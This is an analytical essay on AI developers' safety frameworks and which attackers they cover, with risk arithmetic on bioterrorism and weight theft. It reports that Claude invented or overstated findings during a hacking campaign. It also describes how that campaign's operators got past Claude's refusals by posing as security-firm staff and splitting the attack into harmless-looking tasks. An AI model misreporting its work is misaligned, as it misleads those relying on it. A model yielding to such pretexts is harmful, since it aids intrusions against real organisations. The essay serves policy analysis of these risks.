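The operators got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing their clients' defences. Each small task looked harmless without the rest of the plan. The persistence of the activity eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

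Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a major discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but published almost none of its evidence and named no ministry, firm or person. It described a well-resourced, professionally coordinated operation against targets of intelligence value, and saw signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. That description would also fit a contractor such as i-Soon. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the group a "suspected" state-sponsored group, but it gave no reason for the weaker wording and may not have meant anything by it.

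Critics also had objections beyond the attribution. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let others search for the same attackers and check the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people in order to have open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first said the attack made thousands of requests per second. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

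LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives and has no bearing on whether the intrusions happened. The missing indicators are a real weakness, and Anthropic did publish some for several groups in its 2026 report. Tentler's doubt is partly consistent with Anthropic's own account, in which most targets seem to have escaped and the model kept making things up. The 80 to 90% figure is also somewhat suspect. In Anthropic's two examples, people account for only about 3 to 5% of the total working time, not 10 to 20%, so the estimate must use another measure of effort, which Anthropic does not define.

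Even on a sceptical reading, the campaign did not require rare skill. Anthropic concluded that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now potentially carry out similar attacks.

### Excluding attackers by sponsor

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), safety frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers such as advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are professional hacking groups, often linked to states. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI and pay more attention to international norms, though it accepts that they could do great harm.

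The label "APT" is a poor guide to who these attackers are. CISA applied it to the people behind CyberAv3ngers, who logged in with default passwords. The FBI, CISA and NSA judged that CARR operated below APT level, although they believe that GRU officers helped create it and probably funded its tools. A developer who assumes an APT is too strong to stop would give up on some attackers whom a changed password would have kept out.

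An exclusion that depends on the sponsor has a similar problem. Suppose a company like i-Soon tried to steal a model's weights. If a ministry had ordered the theft, an exclusion for state-sponsored attackers, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 security standard, might apply. If the company had acted on its own and hoped to find a buyer later, it would have had no sponsor at the time. Unless the ministry also lent the company people or tools, defences would work equally well in both cases.

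A group can also lose its state sponsor and otherwise stay the same. According to an advisory from the FBI, CISA and NSA, CARR's administrators had become unhappy with the GRU's support by late September 2024. They and an administrator from NoName057(16) formed a new group, Z-Pentest, which used CARR's methods without GRU involvement. In the same month as the advisory, the Justice Department treated Z-Pentest as another name for CARR and alleged that the GRU had founded, funded and directed the group. The FBI contributed to both versions. A company that sees only its own users' accounts is unlikely to be able to determine whether a state still sponsors such a group.

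A filter would also have to settle the question within seconds, but the indictment of Yin became public more than eleven years after his alleged hacking began. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, a warning issued in April 2026 by seven US agencies including the FBI, CISA and NSA, attributed attacks on industrial controllers to an Iranian-affiliated group. The agencies still had not named the group when they updated the warning in July.

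Companies sometimes learn more because users are careless. Anthropic found three Iranian propaganda operations whose staff hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs but then told Claude which institutions they worked for. In another case, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites. Many of the articles favoured the Congolese government, but Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for them and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

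### Whether behaviour is enough

A developer might reply that none of this matters, because safeguards respond to what users do. A filter can block a request to write ransomware regardless of who sent it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now have filters that block requests for plainly prohibited work as they arrive.

Their data also support the reply. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many known attack techniques as its 30. It differed from them in having software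 that linked the techniques together. A system that looks for such chains of activity could detect a state group, a contractor or a criminal in the same way. But the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it reveals little about attackers who were inconspicuous enough to escape.

Behaviour is least informative when attackers and defenders do the same things. A security firm testing a client's network also scans for weaknesses, writes code to exploit them and tries stolen passwords. Anthropic handles this by sending riskier dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, which gives defenders continued access. Anthropic must then judge who the customer is, although it need not identify a foreign sponsor. GTG-1002 lied about working for security firms, but i-Soon did sell security services and training, and the student in Changsha had worked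 for a security firm. Credential checks might therefore admit some of the people it is most important to exclude.

According to Anthropic, one French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely through access keys stolen from other customers, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. A filter could still block a harmful request, but each account's history and verified identity belonged to someone else. Banning an account would punish its owner and leave the attacker free to use the next key.

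The reply also leaves out decisions that a company makes before any request arrives. Testers measure how well a filter holds up by imitating an attacker, and the company has to decide how much persistence, money and programming skill to give them. If it excludes all state-sponsored groups, it may never test against someone who divides an attack into innocent-looking tasks and connects the model to ordinary security tools. Anthropic found criminals and a lone hacktivist using publicly available software that does much of this work, so attackers no longer need a state's help to do it.

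## Which attackers the published safety frameworks cover

Zhang collected every description of attackers using cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from twelve developers' safety frameworks as they stood on 21 April 2026. Together with later texts, the survey shows that some developers name attackers between the novice and the state. Seven of the twelve do so in at least one capability threshold.

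Zhang did not use the newest texts from three of the companies. Anthropic has since moved from version 3.1 of its policy to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, came out four days before Zhang's cut-off date, but Zhang quoted version 3.0. OpenAI still uses its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which it applied to Astra in August 2026. The company also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law.

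The table combines these texts with Zhang's quotations and with the passages on weight security in METR's comparison. "Weapons" means all four kinds.

| Developer and date | Domain | Attacker named | What the naming governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Weapons | Someone who is not a subject expert | Threshold |
| | Cyber | A "moderately skilled actor" | Threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | Threshold |
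| | | Individuals and relatively small teams | Recommended safeguard strength and weight security |
| | Novel chemical and biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Threshold |
| | | Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers | Recommended safeguard strength and weight security |
| G42, February 2025 | Biology | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Threshold |
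| | All | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups | Weight security |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Threshold |
| | All misuse | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Weight security |
| Magic, July 2024 | Biology | A non-expert, or an expert | Threshold |
| | Cyber | A talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, or an expert | Threshold |
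| | All | Non-state attackers, and eventually states | Weight security |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemistry and biology | Small cells of low or moderate skill, or well-resourced groups of high skill | Threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Weapons | Low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert attackers | Thresholds at different levels |
| | Cyber | Low-skilled, low-to-medium-skilled, and well-resourced expert attackers | Thresholds at different levels |
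| | All | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | Weight security |
| OpenAI, both documents | Chemistry and biology | A novice, or an expert | Thresholds at different levels |
| | Cyber | "Small organizations" | Threshold |
| xAI, 2025 | All | A motivated non-state attacker | Weight security |
| Cohere, Naver and Nvidia | | Nobody | |

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia are also the three companies for which METR found no capability thresholds, so they have not said at what point stronger safeguards would begin. Several large developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, are missing. Zhang points out that such companies have mostly published nothing about the attackers they have in mind, although they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

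### One graduate, two labels

Some of the counterexamples, including Microsoft's, are weaker than they look. Microsoft's example of a medium-skilled attacker is a person with an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), while Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as its example of a basic technical background. Microsoft would therefore class a chemistry graduate with no practical experience of weapons as medium-skilled, while Anthropic would consider the same person close to a novice. Because a novice may have a basic technical education, Microsoft's medium-skilled category mostly describes novices.

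Amazon's moderately skilled hacker is a better counterexample, because the company's example is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, the harmful field itself, and not just of computing. For weapons, however, Amazon names only non-experts.

Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources, without giving figures or mentioning skill, so a skilled virologist with no money and a teenager might both count as low-resourced. Meta mentions skill but groups low and moderate skill together. In the version of its scenarios that METR quotes, small cells of people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact, and only highly skilled groups appear in the scenarios for high-impact weapons. The April 2026 version keeps these descriptions of the attackers.

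One of the oldest descriptions of a moderately skilled attacker is also the most concrete. In 2024 Magic, a small company that builds programming models, described a malicious computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could imitate that person. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a threshold for cyberattack that mentions no attacker. A newer OpenAI document has an almost identical threshold that adds "small organizations", but this is much vaguer than Magic's description, since a small organisation might be four amateurs or a ransomware crew.

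Vague labels matter because the companies also promise realistic tests. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model, and Microsoft wants testers to assume the resources attackers would have. Zhang objects that nobody can check such a promise without knowing who the attacker is, and gives the example of how many attempts testers allow. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 10% in five attempts and 87% in a hundred. A hundred attempts is the fair test for an attacker who can pay for them and recognise the one that worked. Five may be enough for someone who would give up or could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

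### Anthropic's upper threshold moves from states to teams

Anthropic has changed its description of the stronger attacker more than any other company has. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its policy added the threshold for moderately resourced state programs. Less than a year later, despite extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help such a program. In a passage that Zhang quotes, it warned that ruling this out "may soon be difficult or impossible".

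Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.1, from April, used a "moderately resourced expert-backed" team, which need not belong to a state, as its example of the stronger attacker. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold again, saying the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic bases its current threshold on the assumption that the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons is a shortage of expertise, held by a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of these specialists. The work runs from designing the agent to spreading it, and the weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline for comparison is what the team could do with only the best AI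 models of 2023.

Anthropic says its example, the team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, is realistic for actual attackers. With less than $10 million and no world-class specialist, the team would fall at the upper end of the middle group. The policy therefore now covers moderately skilled attackers, who have replaced the state program in it.

That coverage applies only to novel weapons, though. The threshold for known weapons still depends on whether a model helps people with a basic technical background. A model that helped the same well-funded team produce a known agent, but did little for a science graduate, would cross neither threshold. Cyberattacks have no threshold either. The 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation, and the 2026 table of thresholds omits them. Anthropic filters cyber requests and bans hackers, but its main policy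 on catastrophic risk does not define which hackers those measures must stop.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that its model does not much raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by individuals or fairly small teams, whether they use the product or steal the weights. This standard sets no upper limit on skill, so it would cover a trained technician acting alone and probably a small funded group, even though the threshold that triggers it concerns people with less training.

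Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself, but offers no guarantee because attackers keep adapting. It promises filters at least as robust as its first generation, access checks for users it exempts from the filters, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

The recommended standard for novel weapons is higher. Even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, or to cause a catastrophe with stolen or altered weights. Anthropic thinks meeting this standard would probably require RAND's Security Level 4. RAND numbers its security levels to match its attacker levels, so a company at Level 4 should be able to stop most OC4 operations, which can draw on a state's resources.

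Anthropic's own plan for novel weapons is more modest. The company will apply protections "at least as strong as" its ASL-3 measures to more kinds of use, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon. It will also identify the most worrying routes and advise policymakers on detecting them early. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons, but it doesn't say the same for novel ones.

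"At least as strong" is a minimum, and Anthropic may well exceed it. But it designed the ASL-3 measures against misuse mainly to stop people with relatively modest resources and expertise. Its threshold now describes a much stronger attacker, yet its plan does not commit it to stronger protection than before. Wider coverage would help against a team whose questions fall outside the topics the filters currently block, but not against a team that can get past the filters.

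Anthropic defends the difference between its plan and its recommendation by citing a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused to build better safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves. This is a considerable retreat from its first policy, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The argument applies better to pausing than to filters, since a company can strengthen a filter and keep developing models. However, a stricter filter also turns away legitimate biologists.

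Anthropic has promised to delay its own work where necessary to meet the higher standard if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or to match their safeguards if all of them have strong ones. These promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so they would not cover a model that crossed only the biology threshold. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise without this restriction. If a competitor introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a release.

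### Who might steal the weights

Moderately skilled attackers appear most often in the frameworks' passages on theft. Microsoft's measures for high-risk models should protect against most cybercrime groups and insiders. xAI wrote that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker. Magic aimed to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, and later for states.

Anthropic's 2025 security standard had the longest list. According to the passage that METR quotes, it covered hacktivists, ordinary criminal hackers and the company's own employees, as well as the organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies already mentioned. It also covered state-sponsored programs that used broad, untargeted techniques, so a contractor working for a ministry was out of scope only if it targeted Anthropic in particular.

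At first, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, and to all insiders whom a state had compromised. That was a large change, since an engineer with a grudge can copy a file without a state's help. The 2026 policy no longer contains either list. Anthropic explains that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that it prefers to focus on the case a developer should make and the attackers that case should address. For known weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft".

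Google DeepMind explains in its framework why it does not go further. It acknowledges that a leak of a model past its weapons threshold could be highly damaging. But it thinks the attackers who would probably gain most from the model, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to be able to mount a theft at OC3, the level of a crime syndicate or a malicious insider.

This is probably true of most of the people it describes. A laboratory technician who would benefit from biological advice has no obvious way into Google's servers. But the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and publish them for anyone to download, or sell them, as prosecutors say i-Soon did with stolen data. Google's argument holds only if thieves keep what they steal, and Google's own warning about leaks suggests they may not.

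Google's recommendations now go beyond its argument. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended RAND's Security Level 2 for models past the weapons threshold, which is enough to stop most OC2 operations. The April 2026 version recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These include background checks, a team that deals only with insider risk, and tests that imitate professional hacking groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the stronger standard. The April 2026 version keeps the old sentence about OC3, although the new measures are partly for attackers of that kind.

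For cyberattack, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage after a theft. It concludes that the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. The argument about weapons would not have worked here, because a ransomware crew might both gain from such a model and be able to steal it.

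Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a commitment that METR quotes, signatories agree to protect their models well enough that the risks from theft and unauthorised access are acceptable. Each company must set a "security goal" that specifies the attackers its security should stop. The goal must include non-state outsiders and insiders, along with any other attackers the company expects, and take account of what its models can do.

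The code therefore rules out a plan that considers only amateurs. It also covers insiders, whereas Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded sophisticated insiders. But "non-state" includes everyone from a student to a crime syndicate, and the code lets the company decide how capable an outsider it must withstand. California's frontier AI law requires even less detail. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties".

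The public can't always see the goal a company has set. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the fuller document it keeps under the code. The summary lists encryption, monitoring and staff screening but doesn't name any outside attacker, though the fuller document may.

### Where each kind of gap appears

Late thresholds, which a model crosses only once it helps novices, are easiest to find in biology. In OpenAI's biology tiers, a model that gives experts minor help or lowers barriers for them is in Tier 1. OpenAI's examples for that tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures in a procedure, both of which a trained technician could use. A model reaches Tier 2 only when it enables novices to create known threats. Tier 3 concerns experts and novel threats, so no tier covers a moderately skilled person who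 wants to make a known threat.

Microsoft ranks attackers in much the same order. It rates a model as medium risk if the model helps a person with a PhD develop a known weapon, high risk if it helps a science graduate do so, and critical if it helps a low-skilled person. The stronger security measures begin at high risk. Microsoft's science graduate resembles OpenAI's novice, so the two companies would probably act at about the same point, despite their different labels. Amazon's weapons threshold, G42's biology threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also apply only after a model can already help more skilled attackers.

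Google and Meta avoid this problem, at least on paper. A model that gave medium-resourced groups a dangerous amount of help would reach Google's weapons threshold even if it did little for amateurs. In April 2026 Google added an earlier threshold for the same attackers, at which the harm would be "significant but not severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for not explaining where one kind of harm ends and the other begins. Amazon and OpenAI also avoid the problem in cybersecurity, where they have thresholds for moderately skilled hackers and small organisations.

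Late triggers now matter less for the most capable hosted models because developers have been cautious about borderline test results. Weaker models may still not trigger safeguards, as in the case of the scientist who planned bird flu experiments with Claude.

Anthropic's plan for novel weapons is the clearest case of safeguards that are too weak, because it names a well-funded team as the attacker but promises no more than the existing level of protection. Its standard for known weapons avoids this problem by covering small teams of any skill level. Most other companies' wording leaves unclear whether their safeguards must stop a skilled attacker. Google requires evidence that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and OpenAI requires evidence that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but neither specifies the attacker's skill. G42 mentions "even a determined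 actor", which describes the attacker's persistence but not their ability. xAI's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, set a limit of one answer to every twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, but a low answer rate on a fixed set of questions may not hold against someone who is good at rephrasing them. Only tests against skilled people can show how strong these safeguards are.

Excluding attackers from scope is the least common gap, and it mostly affects states. Anthropic's 2025 security standard is the clearest example, and its exclusion of sophisticated insiders covered much of the middle group. Google comes close when it declines to add stronger protection against states that might steal a cyber model. It also considers ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against employees who might misuse a model themselves. None of the wording that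 Zhang and METR collected excludes technicians, small funded groups or ordinary criminals. In the middle group, such exclusions mainly affect people whose status is unclear, such as an employee with access to the weights or a contractor who may be working for a ministry.

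## Whether skill or numbers decide who poses the greater risk

Basing thresholds on novices matters less if the people they overlook would do little harm. Moderately skilled attackers are more likely than novices to succeed, but there are far fewer of them. Simple arithmetic can show which difference affects risk more, although nobody has measured most of the figures well.

### The expected-harm formula

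The expected harm from any tier of attacker, such as novices or experts, is the product of four numbers:

*expected harm = number of people × share with intent × chance of success × harm if successful*

To judge an AI model, one needs only the part of the harm that the model causes. If the model changes nothing but the chance of success, that part is:

*added harm = number of people × share with intent × increase in the chance of success × harm if successful*

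An expert who would succeed anyway contributes a great deal to expected harm and nothing to added harm.

Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people given the chance. The United States, with about 300 million people, would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 or so biology PhDs would include on average only 0.2. For the two groups to pose equal risk, a PhD would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as the average American.

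The size of the group in between depends on who is counted. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses US government statistics showing that about 435,000 Americans receive a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject each year, and multiplies by 25 years to get about 10.9 million people. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera consulted the biosecurity researcher Michael Montague, who started with a much smaller group of 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and PhDs in industry.

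| Group in the US | People | Attackers, at one in a million | Times likelier to succeed than the average American, for equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 300 million | 300 | 1 |
| STEM graduates | 10.9 million | 10.9 | 28 |
| Montague's starting group | 400,000 to 700,000 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 430 to 750 |
| Biology PhDs | 200,000 | 0.2 | 1,500 |

Most STEM graduates have never worked in a biology laboratory, so Montague's group is closer to the moderately skilled, though it includes some experts. A ratio of 430 isn't demanding for a task that hardly anyone can do. If the average American had one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, a technician would need less than a 1% chance.

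### How a chain of steps rewards skill

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. The chance of completing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power, meaning their skill and resources. The number of attackers falls steeply as power rises. Because the model multiplies the chances for all the steps, a modest advantage at each step becomes a much larger one overall.

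In an invented example, there are a million novices, 10,000 moderately skilled people and 100 experts. They pass each step 20%, 60% and 90% of the time. If all of them tried, the expected number of successes would be:

| Steps in the chain | Novices | Moderately skilled | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 81 |
| 5 | 320 | 778 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 60 | 35 |
| 20 | Almost none | 0.4 | 12 |

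As the number of steps in an attack increases, the greatest risk shifts from the most numerous attackers to the most skilled. On these figures, moderately skilled attackers pose the greatest risk in between. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that a powerful actor would probably be behind any biological event that occurred, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits attackers most.

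Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, builds on the point about the hardest step by arguing that, for a global catastrophe, this step is finding out how a new organism spreads in the real world. He considers it at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. Spread depends mostly on the environment, so he thinks neither better biotechnology nor AI can remove the need for testing. If so, only well-resourced groups that intend harm could succeed, and most moderately skilled attackers would not matter. Montague also describes Sandberg and Nelson as finding that weak actors make up most of the danger, which is nearly the reverse of their main result.

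Montague's multiplier is a judgement rather than a measurement, and his conclusion covers only new organisms with global consequences. An attacker could still kill many people with a known disease, or with one that does not spread between people.

### Who is dangerous now, and whom AI would make dangerous

Righetti applies a longer version of the expected-harm formula to individuals and groups of up to five who try to cause an epidemic. He divides success into three steps in which the attackers make a virus in the laboratory, they overcome practical obstacles such as detection, and the release grows into an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He then compares the present with a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus and helps them plan an attack.

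Multiplying his central estimates separately for each group, up to the point where the attacker releases a virus, gives these results for the whole world:

| Group | People with enough money | Laboratory success, now and with AI | Attempts per million people per year, now and with AI | Releases per 1,000 years, now and with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 6.0, 12.1 | 6.0 |
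| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 1.6, 34.3 | 32.8 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.5, 10.4 | 9.9 |

PhDs account for about three quarters of the present risk, but STEM graduates account for two thirds of the increase. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if nobody added safeguards. His 90% range for the present figure runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and reached similar medians, though their individual estimates varied widely.

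The increase among graduates is large partly because the scenario assumes that AI helps them. Righetti also assumes that twice as many graduates would try if their odds improved, and without that assumption their increase would be less than half as large. The table also doesn't show whether novices or moderately skilled people matter more, because developers disagree about whether a STEM graduate is a novice or moderately skilled, and Righetti has no separate group for laboratory technicians.

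Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected total risk to rise less than novices' success. They predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. If nothing else changed, that would mean novices cause a quarter of the present risk, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but Righetti's graduates and others together account for almost the same share of risk.

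### Whether help for novices is a late warning

Some people who work on biological risk regard novice uplift as a late warning. By the time a model can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work, they argue, it has long been helping partly trained people past the particular obstacles that stopped them. A company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will therefore act too late. The argument needs four premises:

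1. Models help partly trained people before they help novices.
2. The help removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped those people.
3. Enough of them intend harm for the earlier increase in risk to matter.
4. Companies wait for evidence about novices before they strengthen safeguards.

AI will probably help more skilled people first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which discusses exercises that Google and Anthropic ran with experts, reports that models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement.

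But a novice can also gain more than a technician, for example from a model that explains only basic technique, which the technician already knows. How much a model helps someone probably depends on whether it can supply what they lack and whether they can use it.

In the five-step example, which group poses the greater risk depends on whether novices can use a model's help. If the model makes one step certain for everyone, successes rise from 778 to 1,296 among the moderately skilled and from 320 to 1,600 among novices, so novices now pose the greater risk. If novices cannot use the help, their successes stay at 320, and nearly all the added risk comes from the moderately skilled.

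Righetti concentrates on non-experts because several sources suggest that skilled individuals and moderately resourced groups can already make dangerous viruses, so AI would make less difference to them. This is a good reason to leave out people who would succeed without AI, but he estimates that PhDs fail in the laboratory four times out of five. If AI doubled their success rate and helped nobody else, total releases in his model would rise by about three quarters, and a trial with novices would not detect the change. This strongly supports the late-warning argument, although it concerns PhDs rather than technicians.

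A trial that finds no clear benefit from AI for novices is weak evidence of safety. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, for example, reported no statistically significant benefit, which leaves open whether AI would have helped trained people.

However, companies do not always wait for such proof, as Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 showed. It is also unclear how late the warning would be. If models improve quickly, they might become able to help novices only months after they can help technicians, and a company with a cautious threshold might lose little time.

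### Whether intent changes with skill

The American example assumes that a PhD is as likely as anyone else to intend harm. Righetti instead estimates that PhDs in laboratory biology are 10 times as likely as STEM graduates to attempt an attack in a given year, and 30 times as likely as people in his lowest group. PhDs are more aware that an attack is possible and have better reason to think they would succeed. If intent were 30 times as common among American PhDs as in the general population, a PhD would need to be only 50 times as likely to succeed, instead of 1,500 times, for the two groups to pose equal risk.

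There is little evidence for the exact figures. Righetti cites a database of 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About half of these people seem to have had a STEM degree, a much higher share than in his model, where graduates make up only about a tenth. But 13 cases is a very small sample, and possibly none of these people wanted to start an epidemic.

Skilled people also have more to lose. An attack could end a scientist's career as well as their freedom, and a scientist may understand better than a novice how easily the work could kill them. These deterrents would make skilled people less likely to intend an attack, but nobody has measured by how much.

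Novices, too, have reason to avoid biology, because other weapons are easier. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks why a disturbed loner would not simply buy a rifle. After interviewing biosecurity professionals, Olvera came to a similar view, that bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to control than biological weapons. The formula's "share with intent" should therefore include only people who would choose the weapon in question. If one person in a million wants to kill millions, the share who would choose a virus must be smaller.

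AI might change attackers' choice of weapon by making a difficult one seem practical. When Righetti raises only graduates' chance of laboratory success to 10%, the model's expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year, and when he raises only their rate of intent to one in a million, they stay below 33,000. When he raises both, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### Groups that recruit

The formula also assumes that one person must have both the skill and the motive. A group can combine one member's motive with another's training, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its science graduates. In the five-step example, someone who passes one step 90% of the time and the other four 60% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. Five such people, each strong at a different step, could succeed in 59% if they worked together perfectly. But any recruit might inform the police, and secrecy makes cooperation harder.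 Righetti's model excludes groups larger than five, so it omits many of the attackers who could gain most from recruiting.

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, published in TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects states and terrorist groups. They add that tests about pandemic viruses are a poor substitute for tests about chemical weapons, explosives or diseases that do not spread between people, because the technical steps differ. Nelson also co-wrote the 2020 chain model.

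Similar criticism predates chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) called it one of the field's "myths" that the growth of amateur biology could give terrorists the knowledge and tools they need.

Organised groups use AI for familiar weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that ISIS operatives have consulted it about homemade bombs and remote-controlled vehicles to deliver them, and that a study found Boko Haram using it to plan attacks and design explosives. These cases support Hersman and Nelson's call for broader testing, but they do not show that such groups want to start a pandemic. Mauroni challenges his readers to name an existing terrorist group with such aims. Bergen's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2026) suggests that US officials who knew the history might have been more sceptical that al-Qaeda could carry out a large attack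 with these weapons.

### Many experts, few attacks

Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* cites a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon. If lack of skill were the main barrier to such attacks, one might expect experts to have carried out many more.

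But a tiny rate of intent would also produce a record with no deliberate epidemics. If 200,000 PhDs go 25 years without deliberately causing one, that is 5 million person-years without a success, which makes rates above roughly 0.6 successes per million people per year unlikely. Righetti's estimates imply only about 0.04 releases per million PhDs per year, and not every release would cause an epidemic. The absence of such attacks is therefore compatible with his estimates and with much lower ones.

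It is also unclear how many experts could make a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated for Olvera that 6,000 to 10,000 people in American academic biology have the skills and equipment. Montague estimated 40 to 70. He thinks very few people can turn an assembled genome into a working virus, and few could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough. If he is right, there would be fewer than two attempts in 25 years even if one in a thousand of these people tried each year. The lack of attacks would then be weak evidence of how many of them intend harm.

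Public records also miss attempts that failed early or that the police kept quiet. Righetti found about 0.3 publicly known ricin incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told him they believed the true number of attempts was above ten.

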